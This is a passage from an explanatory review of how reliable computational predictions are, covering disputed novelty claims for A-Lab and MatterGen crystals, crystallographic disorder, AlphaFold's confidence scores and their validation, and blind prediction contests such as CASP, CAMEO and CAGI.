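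For example, Leeman and colleagues explained the diffraction pattern of the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample as a mixture of two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds. One of these compounds, which makes up 21% of the sample by weight, has the same composition as the target, but its zirconium and tin atoms share sites at random. They take this as evidence that the synthesis failed. Under the A-Lab's definition, the compound could count as the target, though it is far from being the main product.

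A result of 36 out of 57 is encouraging for someone who wants to know whether the predicted elements will combine in roughly the predicted structure. It does not support the claim of 41 novel compounds, and the authors effectively concede this in the correction.

Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not obtain, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Two of those 11 later formed after regrinding, so a failed synthesis is weak evidence against a prediction. Across all targets, only 30% of the 353 recipes worked.

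The team traced three failures to the calculations. YbMoO₄ seemed stable because a poor choice of input for ytterbium understated the stability of a competing oxide. La₅Mn₅O₁₆ kept turning into LaMnO₃, which chemists make routinely but DFT puts 120 meV per atom above the hull. The targets were all on or very near the hull, and among them calculated stability had no clear relationship with success.

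### How common disorder is

About half of the crystals that chemists have measured are disordered. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, found disorder in 102,637 of 219,719 ICSD entries (47%). In most of these, different elements share a site. In others, a site is only partly filled or an atom is spread over several positions. *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* (2025) reports a share of about 50% among structures measured near room temperature, excluding compounds that contain hydrogen.

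Jakob and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate from a chemical formula alone whether elements would share sites. They used 118,684 ICSD structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, of which 35% were disordered, and held out 30% for testing. The network classified 90% of the test structures correctly. Calling every structure ordered would have scored 65%, and a simpler method, based on how often each pair of elements shares a site, scored 75%. The team split the data at random, so some formulas may appear in both the training and test sets, which may have raised the network's score a little.

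They then applied the network to predicted crystals, using two cut-offs for labelling a formula as disordered. The balanced cut-off is a predicted probability of disorder of at least 50%. The stricter one is at least 70%, which kept the false positive rate on the test set just below 5%.

| Collection | Labelled disordered, 70% cut-off | Labelled disordered, 50% cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials Project, without ICSD compounds | 39% | 47% |
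| GNoME | 80% | 84% |

If the 5% false positive rate also held for GNoME, at least 79% of the formulas would really be disordered. But Jakob and colleagues caution that their estimate for GNoME is quite uncertain. GNoME's crystals tend to contain more elements, and the project looked for formulas missing from other databases, so many of its formulas are unlike anything in the network's training data.

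Two small checks suggest that the network can detect disorder outside its training data. Jakob and colleagues tested it on 23 A-Lab products for which Leeman and colleagues had identified known disordered versions, and it labelled 16 of them disordered. It also labelled 9 of Cheetham and Seshadri's 10 random crystals disordered. The checks don't measure how often the network mislabels ordered compounds outside that data, because chemists already considered all 33 compounds disordered.

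A compound that the network labels disordered may still exist, and may even be new, but with its atoms arranged differently from the prediction. Jakob and colleagues think ordered models remain useful because they can give a rough estimate of a disordered material's properties. They suggest using the network to decide which candidates need more computationally demanding calculations that account for disorder.

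### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

The team that developed MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, knew about the problem of disorder and wrote a program to deal with it, but they still seem to have mistaken a known oxide for a new one.

In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used MatterGen to design crystals with target values of the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They generated 32,768 candidates and kept the 7,919 that contained oxygen, because oxides are often easier to make. Further filters for stability and novelty left 75, and experts chose four to try in the laboratory.

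One of the four syntheses worked. The target was TaCr₂O₆, which DFT placed 24 meV per atom above the hull. MatterGen had proposed an ordered structure, but tantalum and chromium shared the same sites in the sample. Zeni and colleagues openly described the product as a disordered version of the predicted compound.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the new sample as a form of TaCrO₄, a disordered oxide with a structure published in 1972. The old oxide has the same arrangement of atoms as the new sample, with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and their dimensions differ by less than 1%. The old oxide was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. According to Juelsholt, the training data also contained three ordered structures with its formula.

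The novelty check uses an ordered-disordered structure matcher, a program that Zeni and colleagues developed with the criticism by Leeman and colleagues in mind. The matcher treats two elements as interchangeable if their electronegativities differ by no more than 1 and their atomic radii by less than 30%. It lets these elements share sites, then tests whether the resulting disordered structure matches the other crystal.

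The matcher ruled out many crystals that had been wrongly counted as novel. In a sample of a million MatterGen crystals, the usual program counted 68% as novel, and the matcher counted 61%. In a search for magnets that avoid scarce elements, the matcher cut the number of stable, unique and novel candidates from 107 to 49.

It most likely missed TaCrO₄ because Zeni and colleagues compared a candidate with a disordered entry only if the proportions of each element agreed to within 10%. Tantalum makes up one in nine atoms in TaCr₂O₆ and one in six in TaCrO₄, so the program probably never compared the two structures. For ordered entries the formulas had to match exactly, which would have excluded the three in the training data. Juelsholt suggests instead that the check failed because the repeating unit can be chosen in different ways.

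Zeni and colleagues tested the matcher on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered alloys, and it matched every one to the right parent. But they generated each version from its parent, so the test would not have exposed a problem with related compounds of different composition.

A second of the four targets, Cr₂MoO₆, turned out to be known. Another group had made it at high temperature and pressure, but it was missing from the ICSD and therefore from the reference data.

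Whether TaCr₂O₆ would count as new depends partly on the definition. Zeni and colleagues called it an open question whether the same elements in different proportions make a distinct material, and chose to assume that they do. Juelsholt replies that tantalum and chromium form this structure over a continuous range of proportions, so a new point within the range is not a discovery unless it has some special value. The known TaCrO₄ is also harder to compress than TaCr₂O₆, with a reported bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals. Zeni and colleagues aimed for 200 for TaCr₂O₆ and measured 169, the highest of four readings that averaged 158.

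The sample may not have had the predicted composition. Zeni and colleagues fitted the pattern with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms (33% tantalum), plus about 2% chromium oxide by weight as an impurity. Juelsholt fitted the same data with 43% tantalum and 57% chromium on the shared sites, plus 10% chromium oxide. Zeni and colleagues had set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible. Vibrations and composition both affect the heights of the peaks, so an error in one distorts the estimate of the other.

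Juelsholt's fit is closer to the data, with a χ² (a measure of misfit) of 1.5, compared with 3.6. However, it includes a correction for an instrument whose details Zeni and colleagues did not publish, and Juelsholt accepts that the new composition could also be wrong. The 2 to 1 ratio of chromium to tantalum in the starting ingredients doesn't show which fit is right, because the two fits imply overall ratios of about 2.1 and 1.8. Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

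Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so the paper does not include their response. Juelsholt could not identify any other published MatterGen compound as already known, except for some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had themselves suspected were disordered.

Researchers have since begun to give language models similar search tasks. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark from the start-up Discovered Materials, models look for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the seven models on the leaderboard, averaging four new materials per run according to calculations. Across all seven, only one material had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the materials in its own laboratory, but the leaderboard does not yet include experimental results.

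## Confidence scores for predicted protein structures

AlphaFold estimates how accurate each part of a predicted protein structure is. Crystal databases list a calculated energy for each entry but rarely estimate its error. When AlphaFold 2 came out in 2021, experiments had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. The AlphaFold Database now has more than 200 million entries, so for most of them AlphaFold's confidence scores are the only direct guide to accuracy.

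### How AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once linked. The obvious way to compare a predicted structure with an experimental one is to lay one over the other and measure the distances between matching atoms in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

The overlay works badly for proteins with several domains, parts that fold independently and can often swing relative to each other. The best overlay usually lines up the largest domain, so a smaller one can look wrong even if AlphaFold predicted its shape correctly.

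Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, described a score that needs no overlay, the local distance difference test. It takes every pair of atoms that are less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure and belong to different residues, and checks whether the prediction has the same distance between them, within some tolerance. The final score is an average over four tolerances:

lDDT = (*f*₀.₅ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₄) / 4

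where *f*ₜ is the share of distances that are right to within *t* ångströms. Suppose an atom has four neighbours, and the predicted distances to them are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. The four shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, so the score is 56%. Any error above 4 Å costs the same, however large it is.

Even a completely wrong structure gets some distances between atoms right. When Mariani and colleagues put protein sequences onto the backbones of unrelated proteins, the median lDDT score was 0.20.

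*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how AlphaFold 2 learned to predict this score. It was trained on proteins with known structures, so a program could calculate the true lDDT of each residue, using only one atom per residue, the alpha carbon (Cα) in the backbone. A small extra network learned to estimate this value from AlphaFold's internal description of the residue. The network can also make this estimate for a new protein whose structure is unknown. The estimate is called the pLDDT and is given on a scale from 0 to 100.

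A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a forecast that the residue's lDDT will be about 90, not a 90% chance that the residue is right. The forecast is accurate on average. When Jumper and colleagues tested it on 10,795 chains newer than the training data, the best-fitting line was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, almost perfect agreement. But individual chains were scattered around the line, with a correlation of 0.76. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.73 for single residues, which means pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy between residues.

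Users mostly rely on two cut-offs. The backbone is generally correct where the score is above 70. Above 90, the side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids) usually point the right way too. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that the first bond of the side chain had the right orientation in 80% of residues scoring above 90.

### Scores for how the parts fit together

Because lDDT depends only on each atom's surroundings, it is largely unaffected by how the domains are arranged. AlphaFold gives other scores for the domains' relative positions.

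The predicted aligned error (PAE) is the expected error in the position of residue *x*, in ångströms, if one aligns the predicted and true structures at residue *y*. AlphaFold gives a PAE for every pair of residues, and users normally view them as a heat map.

The other two scores, pTM and ipTM, summarize the same pairwise errors. The TM-score is a standard measure of overall similarity between two structures, from 0 to 1. The pTM is AlphaFold's estimate of the TM-score for the whole prediction, and the ipTM is a version for the interface between chains.

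| Score | Question it answers | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pLDDT | Are the immediate surroundings of this residue right? | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| PAE | If this residue is in the right place, how far off is that one? | Å, lower is better |
| pTM | Is the overall shape right? | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| ipTM | Are the chains in the right positions relative to each other? | 0 to 1, higher is better |

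To get the pTM, AlphaFold lines up the structures at one residue, converts each expected error *e* into a value of roughly 1 / (1 + (*e*/*d*₀)²), and averages over the chain. It repeats this for every residue and keeps the highest average. The constant *d*₀ depends on the length of the protein and is about 5.3 Å for 200 residues.

In a hypothetical protein with two domains of 100 residues each, every residue has a pLDDT of 92. The PAE is 2 Å between residues in the same domain and 25 Å between residues in different domains. To calculate pTM, AlphaFold converts an error of 2 Å to 0.87 and one of 25 Å to 0.04. Whichever residue it aligns the structures on, half the residues score 0.87 and half score 0.04, so the pTM is about 0.46. If the domains were separate chains, the ipTM would be about 0.04, because it counts only errors between chains.

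A biologist could use this prediction to study a pocket inside either domain, but should ignore the angle between the domains and any pocket that seems to lie where they meet. The PAE may be high because the domains swing freely and have no fixed angle, or because they have a fixed arrangement that AlphaFold failed to find.

The ipTM averages over all the residues in a chain, including floppy tails that have no fixed position and play no part in the binding. *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (Dunbrack, 2025) illustrates this known fault with the binding of KRAS, a protein often involved in cancer, to part of another protein, RAF1. With only the well-ordered parts of both proteins, the ipTM is 0.9. It stays at 0.9 if a floppy stretch is added to RAF1, because AlphaFold can line up the structures on a good residue in RAF1 and average over KRAS, which is still fully ordered. When both chains have floppy stretches,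 the average over either chain includes floppy residues, and the ipTM tends to fall even if the predicted interface is the same. Dunbrack proposes a replacement, ipSAE, that counts only pairs of residues with a low PAE.

Many users instead cut off the floppy parts and run AlphaFold again. *Assessing the validity of leucine zipper constructs predicted by AlphaFold* (2025) shows a risk of doing so, using two proteins, FosB and JunD, that pair up through a short helical segment. The full-length proteins had low ipTMs. With only the helical segments, all three possible pairings scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Trimming raised the scores, but the study concluded that AlphaFold2-Multimer, the version for complexes, still did not seem able to distinguish pairs that were likely to form in living cells from unlikely ones.

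Recalculating the score can't correct errors in the PAE itself. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) therefore also computes the summary scores from the true errors to show how much the ranking of models depends on an accurate PAE.

High ipTMs have some experimental support. In a study of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, researchers chemically linked residues that lie close together in the cell, then checked whether AlphaFold's predicted complexes also placed those residues close together. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that complexes with an ipTM above 0.85 rarely conflicted with these links. Between 0.55 and 0.85, some complexes fitted the links well and others badly.

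### Predictions compared with density maps

AlphaFold 2 had already done very well in CASP, a blind prediction contest. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) tested it more strictly in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by comparing its predictions directly with X-ray data from protein crystals.

Crystallographers use X-rays to calculate a map of the electron density in the crystal, then build a model of the protein to fit the map. The detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which the calculation also needs. Crystallographers often take the phases from an existing model, but this can bias the map toward that model.

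Terwilliger and colleagues used 102 maps that did not depend on the models the original researchers had deposited in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the maps came from an automated procedure that starts with an AlphaFold prediction and repeatedly rebuilds it to fit the X-ray data. Any trace of the starting model in the maps would probably have favoured AlphaFold.

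The first four rows of the table give the errors in alpha-carbon positions and come from *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination* (Terwilliger and Williams, 2024). The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms and comes from *AlphaFold2 vs. Crystal Structures*, UCSF's summary of the test.

| Residues compared | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
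| --- | --- | --- |
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score works as a ranking, but even in the top band, the errors are about twice as large as the differences between experimental structures of the same protein. Some of those differences are real changes in shape, since a protein can bend a little when it packs differently in a crystal. A third of residues scoring between 70 and 80 are off by more than 2 Å, even though 70 is the usual cut-off for a confident prediction.

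AlphaFold's predictions also fitted the maps less well than the deposited models did, with an average correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.86. This comparison somewhat favors the deposited models, because crystallographers had adjusted them to fit the same X-ray measurements. The pairs of experimental structures are a better basis for comparison.

Much of the error was a gentle warping of the whole molecule. Over whole chains, the typical deviation was 1.0 Å for AlphaFold and 0.6 Å for the pairs of experimental structures. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly distorted one structure towards the other, both figures fell to 0.4 Å. A gradual warp barely changes the distances between neighbouring atoms, which may be partly why pLDDT doesn't reflect it.

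Some of the errors were local, however. Among residues with moderate to high pLDDT, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. For the experimental pairs, the figures were 6% and 2%. The incompatible share was also 7% among residues that matter for the protein's function, which are often the ones drug designers care about.

Accuracy can vary between predictions with the same level of confidence. The UCSF summary shows parts of several predictions in which every residue has a pLDDT above 90. The one for PDB entry 7WAA is within 0.5 Å of the deposited model, while the one for 7S5L is off by 2.1 Å and lies partly outside the measured density.

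Terwilliger and colleagues call predictions "valuable hypotheses", meaning that they are good enough to work with but that experiments still have to confirm the details. They particularly recommend experiments for details that involve something missing from the prediction, such as a bound molecule. Paul Adams, one of the researchers, said in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that the models are very useful for comparing proteins across evolution, but designing a drug to fit a protein requires experimental data.

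The paper's title also says that predictions "accelerate" experiments, and the evidence for that is strong. Terwilliger's group had earlier tested an automated procedure on 215 structures that had originally required extra experiments to recover the phases. Starting from an AlphaFold prediction, the procedure found a usable solution for 208 of them, and in 87% of cases it went on to build a good model.

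AlphaFold does better against structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) than against crystal structures. NMR measures proteins in solution, but it often gives less data to build a model from. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a comparison of 904 human proteins in which the AlphaFold model scored significantly better than the deposited NMR structures for 30% of proteins and worse for 2%.

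Experimental structures also have a score for each residue. For X-ray structures, it is usually the real-space correlation coefficient, which compares the electron density calculated from the residue's atoms with the density in the experimental map. A value near 1 means that the atoms fit the map well, while a low value means that the measurements don't support their positions.

Both scores tend to be low for a flexible loop, but they rest on different evidence. The correlation coefficient uses measurements of the protein itself, although the crystallographer has already adjusted the model to fit them better. pLDDT depends instead on how accurate AlphaFold was on its training proteins, so it can be high for a residue that an X-ray map would immediately show to be wrong.

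AlphaFold files store pLDDT in the column that experimental files use for the B-factor, which makes the two easy to confuse. The B-factor describes how blurred an atom's position is, so a high value is a bad sign, unlike a high pLDDT. Crystallography programs such as Phenix convert the values before using a prediction.

### What a low score means

In the human proteome, the full set of human proteins, AlphaFold 2 is confident about most residues. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* (2022) gives the following shares:

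| pLDDT | Share of predicted human residues |
| --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 39% |
| 70–90 | 24% |
| 50–70 | 10% |
| Below 50 | 27% |

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues give slightly lower figures, with 58.0% of residues scoring above 70 and 35.7% above 90. They count all human residues, including those in proteins too long for them to predict. Experimental structures covered 17% of residues at the time.

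About 4.1 million human residues have a pLDDT above 90. If the error rate from the density maps applied to them, about 400,000 would be off by more than 2 Å, and pLDDT alone would not show which ones.

Many low scores are correct because those stretches of the protein have no stable shape. Biologists call this intrinsic disorder, which is unrelated to the mixing of elements in disordered crystals. One earlier study estimated that 37% to 50% of residues in human proteins are disordered. pLDDT detects disorder well, although DeepMind did not design it for that purpose. On a standard benchmark, a randomly chosen disordered residue had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time.

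A low score can also have other causes. Some regions take shape only when they bind to another protein, which is absent when AlphaFold predicts a single chain. AlphaFold also relies on comparing the sequence with those of related proteins, and Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 of them. Sometimes AlphaFold fails to predict a stable structure that does exist.

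*Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025), a study from Duke University, sorts low-pLDDT regions by how their predicted structure looks. In addition to pLDDT, it checks packing, which is how many contacts a residue has with other parts of the protein, and whether the bond angles and other geometry are plausible for a protein.

| Type of region | pLDDT | Packing | Implausible geometry |
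| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | 70 or more | Dense | Rare |
| Unpacked high-pLDDT | 70 or more | Sparse | Rare |
| Near-predictive | Below 70 | Dense | Rare |
| Pseudostructure | Below 70 | Sparse | Rare |
| Barbed wire | Below 70 | Sparse | Common |
| Unphysical | Below 70 | Dense | Common |

"Barbed wire" is the Duke team's name for wide, looping coils that touch almost nothing and have bond angles that are impossible in a real protein. The coordinates there are meaningless except as a sign that the region may be disordered. The team speculates that AlphaFold stopped modelling these regions early and joined the residues in some default way. If so, the bad geometry helps by making the regions easy to recognise.

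Pseudostructure is more misleading than barbed wire. Viewing programs often draw it as neat helices and strands, but most of the hydrogen bonds that would hold them together are weak or missing. A cut-off at 50 removes most barbed wire but leaves a lot of pseudostructure.

Near-predictive regions have low scores but look like properly folded protein, and some are close to correct. The Duke team found 551 predictions for human proteins with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues. Only 35 of these had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. The best matches were parts of a large complex that helps start protein synthesis. One had very low pLDDT but aligned well with the experimental structure, apart from some distortions and a few loops. Deleting everything with a pLDDT below 70 can therefore throw away useful structure, though these are selected examples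 and don't establish how often near-predictive regions are right.

At the other extreme, some high-scoring regions have little contact with the rest of the protein. Most are long helices that stick out. *Fold or flop* (2026) notes that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy, so a helix can score well even if it is in the wrong place. Many of these helices form only when the protein binds a partner or sits in a membrane, so the prediction may show a shape that the protein doesn't have on its own. *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2* (2023) studies such regions.

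### What the scores leave out

AlphaFold is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Its confidence scores estimate how well the prediction would match such a structure.

A confidence score does not show whether a protein has other shapes. Cereblon, a human protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open on its own and closes when it binds certain drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3 always predicted the closed form, with or without the drug. Running it repeatedly with different random seeds did not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. Alternative shapes also make the scores harder to test. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared pTM with the true TM-score for 151 long chains, the prediction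 whose pTM most exceeded its true TM-score looked like a plausible alternative shape of the protein.

AlphaFold 2 also leaves out ligands, the small molecules and ions that bind to proteins. It can sometimes arrange the side chains correctly around a missing zinc ion, presumably because its training data contained many similar sites. AlphaFold 3 includes ligands and gives confidence scores for them. Abramson and colleagues found that these scores track accuracy well, but their analysis did not exclude proteins similar to the training data. A model that has memorised how a ligand binds will look both confident and accurate. In a separate benchmark of ligand binding, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong handedness at some atom, meaning that part of the molecule was a mirror image of the real one.

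The scores are also a poor guide to the effects of mutations. Changing one amino acid can make a protein unstable, but AlphaFold may still predict nearly the same structure with nearly the same pLDDT, because the related sequences it relies on have hardly changed. Kovalevskiy and colleagues list the effects of single mutations among the program's current limitations. A high pLDDT at a position therefore doesn't show whether the protein would tolerate a change there.

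The scores are useful for filtering designed proteins. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a project to design proteins that bind to a chosen target. Keeping only the designs with an average PAE below 10 Å between the two chains raised the success rate 8- to 30-fold. But some designers also change a protein's sequence to maximise AlphaFold's confidence. A high score is then weak evidence that the design will work, because the search would have found a high-scoring sequence whether or not the design works.

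*Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* (2026) describes eight natural membrane proteins redesigned to be less water-repellent. AlphaFold 3 gave most of the new versions high pLDDT values, but the paper cautions that pLDDT comes from the training data, which limits what researchers can infer from it about real experimental conditions.

AlphaFold 3 also introduced a new type of error. It is a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and removes the noise step by step. Such models tend to produce sharp local detail even where the atoms' positions are uncertain, so AlphaFold 3 can produce a compact, realistic structure for a region that has none. DeepMind added AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data so that the new model would predict long, loose loops for disordered regions. Abramson and colleagues say that this greatly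 reduced the problem. The false structures that remain usually have very low confidence, but they may lack the stringy look that helps AlphaFold 2 users recognize disordered regions.

Later evaluations suggest that the problem is still common. *The Disordome Paradigm* (2026) cites an analysis of disordered proteins in which AlphaFold 3 mistook disorder for order, or the reverse, in a fifth to a third of residues. The rate of invented order alone is therefore lower. According to *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions* (2025), AlphaFold 2 and 3 also remain weak at predicting how disordered regions bind to other proteins. One reason it gives is that the sequences of these regions vary a lot between related proteins, which leaves AlphaFold with less to compare.

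## Blind prediction contests in structural biology and genetics

AlphaFold's confidence scores are estimates of its own errors, so they need independent tests, ideally on proteins whose structures nobody has published. Structural biologists have tested predictions this way since 1994 in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Geneticists and crystallographers hold similar contests.

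### How CASP works

Every two years, CASP asks laboratories to keep newly solved structures secret for a few months. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains that the laboratories tell the organisers about a structure before releasing it to the Protein Data Bank, and the organisers publish only the sequence. Research groups submit predicted structures, which independent assessors then compare with the experimental one. CASP's (2026) rules for the latest round bar assessors from competing in the category they judge. Laboratories must not release a paper, preprint or conference material about a target until the modelling phase is over.

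Assessors can add measures of their own, but CASP also calculates standard scores for every entry. The best known is GDT, the global distance test. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and counts how many alpha carbons are close to their correct positions. The usual version averages the results for four distances:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*ₜ is the percentage of residues within *t* ångströms. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 82.5. The program finds the best overlay separately for each distance, so one misplaced loop doesn't spoil the score for the rest. Unlike lDDT, GDT drops if two correctly predicted domains are at the wrong angle to each other. Assessors therefore divide some proteins into "evaluation units" and score each one separately.

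### Single proteins

In CASP's early years, assessors mainly wanted to know whether the methods were useful at all. AlphaFold 2 changed that at CASP14 in 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports a median GDT_TS above 90 at CASP14 for the closest model submitted by any group for each evaluation unit. The scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all at CASP16 in 2024, although AlphaFold 3 was out by then.

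Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include CASP's organisers, think that for most proteins predictions now agree with experiment about as well as experimental uncertainty allows. That may be true when agreement is measured by GDT, but GDT is too coarse to settle the question. In the density-map comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues, even the residues with AlphaFold's highest confidence scores were typically about twice as far off as those in a second experimental structure. GDT gives both the maximum score because both errors are below its strictest cutoff of 1 Å.

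CASP16 received over 128,000 submissions from 110 groups for 101 targets. Entrants found the right overall fold for every single-protein evaluation unit, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. The remaining errors were mostly in large proteins. Of the 21 units whose best GDT_TS was below 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 residues.

The score of the closest model from any group overstates the accuracy a user can expect, since someone with a new protein can't know which group's model will turn out best. The top entrant, Yang-Server, scored slightly lower. It used AlphaFold but collected related sequences more carefully. The public AlphaFold 3 server had a similar median score but produced poor models more often.

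### Complexes, ligands and RNA

For complexes of several chains, CASP scores how many of the contacts between chains are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best models at CASP16 had a median score of about 0.8. Accuracy had jumped in 2022 but improved only a little in 2024, and the assessors suspected that some of that gain came from easier targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

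The structures of antibodies bound to their targets are especially hard to predict. AlphaFold relies heavily on how related proteins have changed together during evolution, and an antibody has no such shared history with the molecule it binds. One group got impressive results by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based docking program, but its scores were still poor for three of the eight antibody complexes.

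The ligand test used 228 complexes from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every entrant. Its median error in the ligand's position was just over 1 Å. Computational chemists usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think 1 Å is a more realistic threshold for a chemist deciding which compound to make next. About half of the AlphaFold 3 predictions met that standard. The targets were also relatively easy, because the Protein Data Bank already contained the same proteins with other ligands.

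Entrants did much worse at predicting how tightly the ligands bind. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.42 with experiment. Ignoring ties, this means they put about 71% of pairs of ligands in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the experimental structures did not improve their predictions.

RNA structure prediction was the clearest failure. When no related structure was known, almost all predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Entrants usually found the standard base pairs that form double helices but missed most of the unusual ones. For one RNA, even the closest model had none of the six unusual pairs seen in the experiment and included one false pair. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of training data.

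Proteins that take several shapes also remain difficult to predict. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one distinct shape, and the assessors judged the predictions for five of them partly successful. Only one of those five had an accurate model of a previously unknown shape.

### How well models rank their own attempts

The CASP16 organisers also tested whether confidence scores could identify the best prediction in a large set. They supplied about 8,000 AlphaFold models for each of many targets and asked groups to choose the five most accurate.

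For single proteins, AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores were best at picking out good models. On the 24 targets where the models differed substantially in quality, the model that AlphaFold rated highest was typically 0.02 lDDT points worse than the best one (on a scale from 0 to 1). The models chosen by the best independent methods were typically about 0.05 worse. This is good evidence for using AlphaFold's pLDDT score to choose between models of the same protein, though the best of 8,000 models can still be wrong.

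The results for complexes were weaker. A simple consensus method, which favours the model most similar to all the others, typically chose a model that scored about 0.1 below the best available on a 0-to-1 scale of interface accuracy, and no individual entrant did better. Consensus also needs hundreds of models, so it is impractical for most users. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the groups that made the best models were not especially good at ranking them.

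Choosing between attempts is also a problem for general-purpose AI. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They did barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

### CASP17 and CAMEO

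For CASP17, held in 2026, the organisers looked for harder targets, such as antibody complexes, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives. They asked laboratories for targets that AlphaFold 3 has trouble predicting: "If it struggles, we want it." For the first time, entrants also had to estimate the accuracy of their own RNA and ligand predictions. Partway through the season, 269 groups had registered.

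A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, antibody complexes and some of the accuracy-estimation tasks, according to the Xinhua news report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their models. The rankings don't show how close the winning models came to experiment. Even the scores will be hard to compare with those from earlier rounds, because the targets were chosen to be difficult.

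CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation), run from Basel, tests prediction servers every week, so developers who update their programs every few months do not have to wait two years for the next CASP. The Protein Data Bank publishes the sequences of new entries a few days before their structures. CAMEO sends a selection of these sequences to the servers, collects their predictions before the structures come out, and scores them automatically, mainly with lDDT. It covers far more proteins than CASP and leaves no time for human intervention. But it has no assessors to examine odd cases, and its targets are limited to what laboratories deposit that week.

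### CAGI and the effects of genetic variants

CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, is a similar contest for genetic variants. The answers are often unpublished laboratory measurements. *Genome interpretation using in silico predictors of variant impact* contrasts this with many published comparisons of variant predictors, which did not account for the possibility that a program had been trained on the test variants.

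One fairly typical challenge involved STK11, a gene linked to lung cancer. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* describes laboratory tests of 28 variants found in tumours, 27 of them missense. The tests measured how well each altered protein attached phosphate groups to itself and how strongly it activated a reporter gene in cells. Four teams submitted predictions without seeing the results, and the assessors added five publicly available programs.

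The laboratory had repeated its measurements, and the assessors took the agreement between repeats as a realistic limit on how closely a program could be expected to match the experiment. The best entrant and three of the public programs came close to that limit at separating variants that had lost their function from those that worked normally.

With so few variants, though, the contest can't measure accuracy precisely. If a program classified 24 of the 28 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 94%.

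Another challenge used 219 variants of *ARSA*, a gene that causes a rare nerve disease when both copies fail. *Evaluation of enzyme activity predictions for variants of unknown significance* reports that the best entry from the 15 teams came from participants in a coding bootcamp using standard machine-learning tools. State-of-the-art deep learning was only slightly better than simpler techniques.

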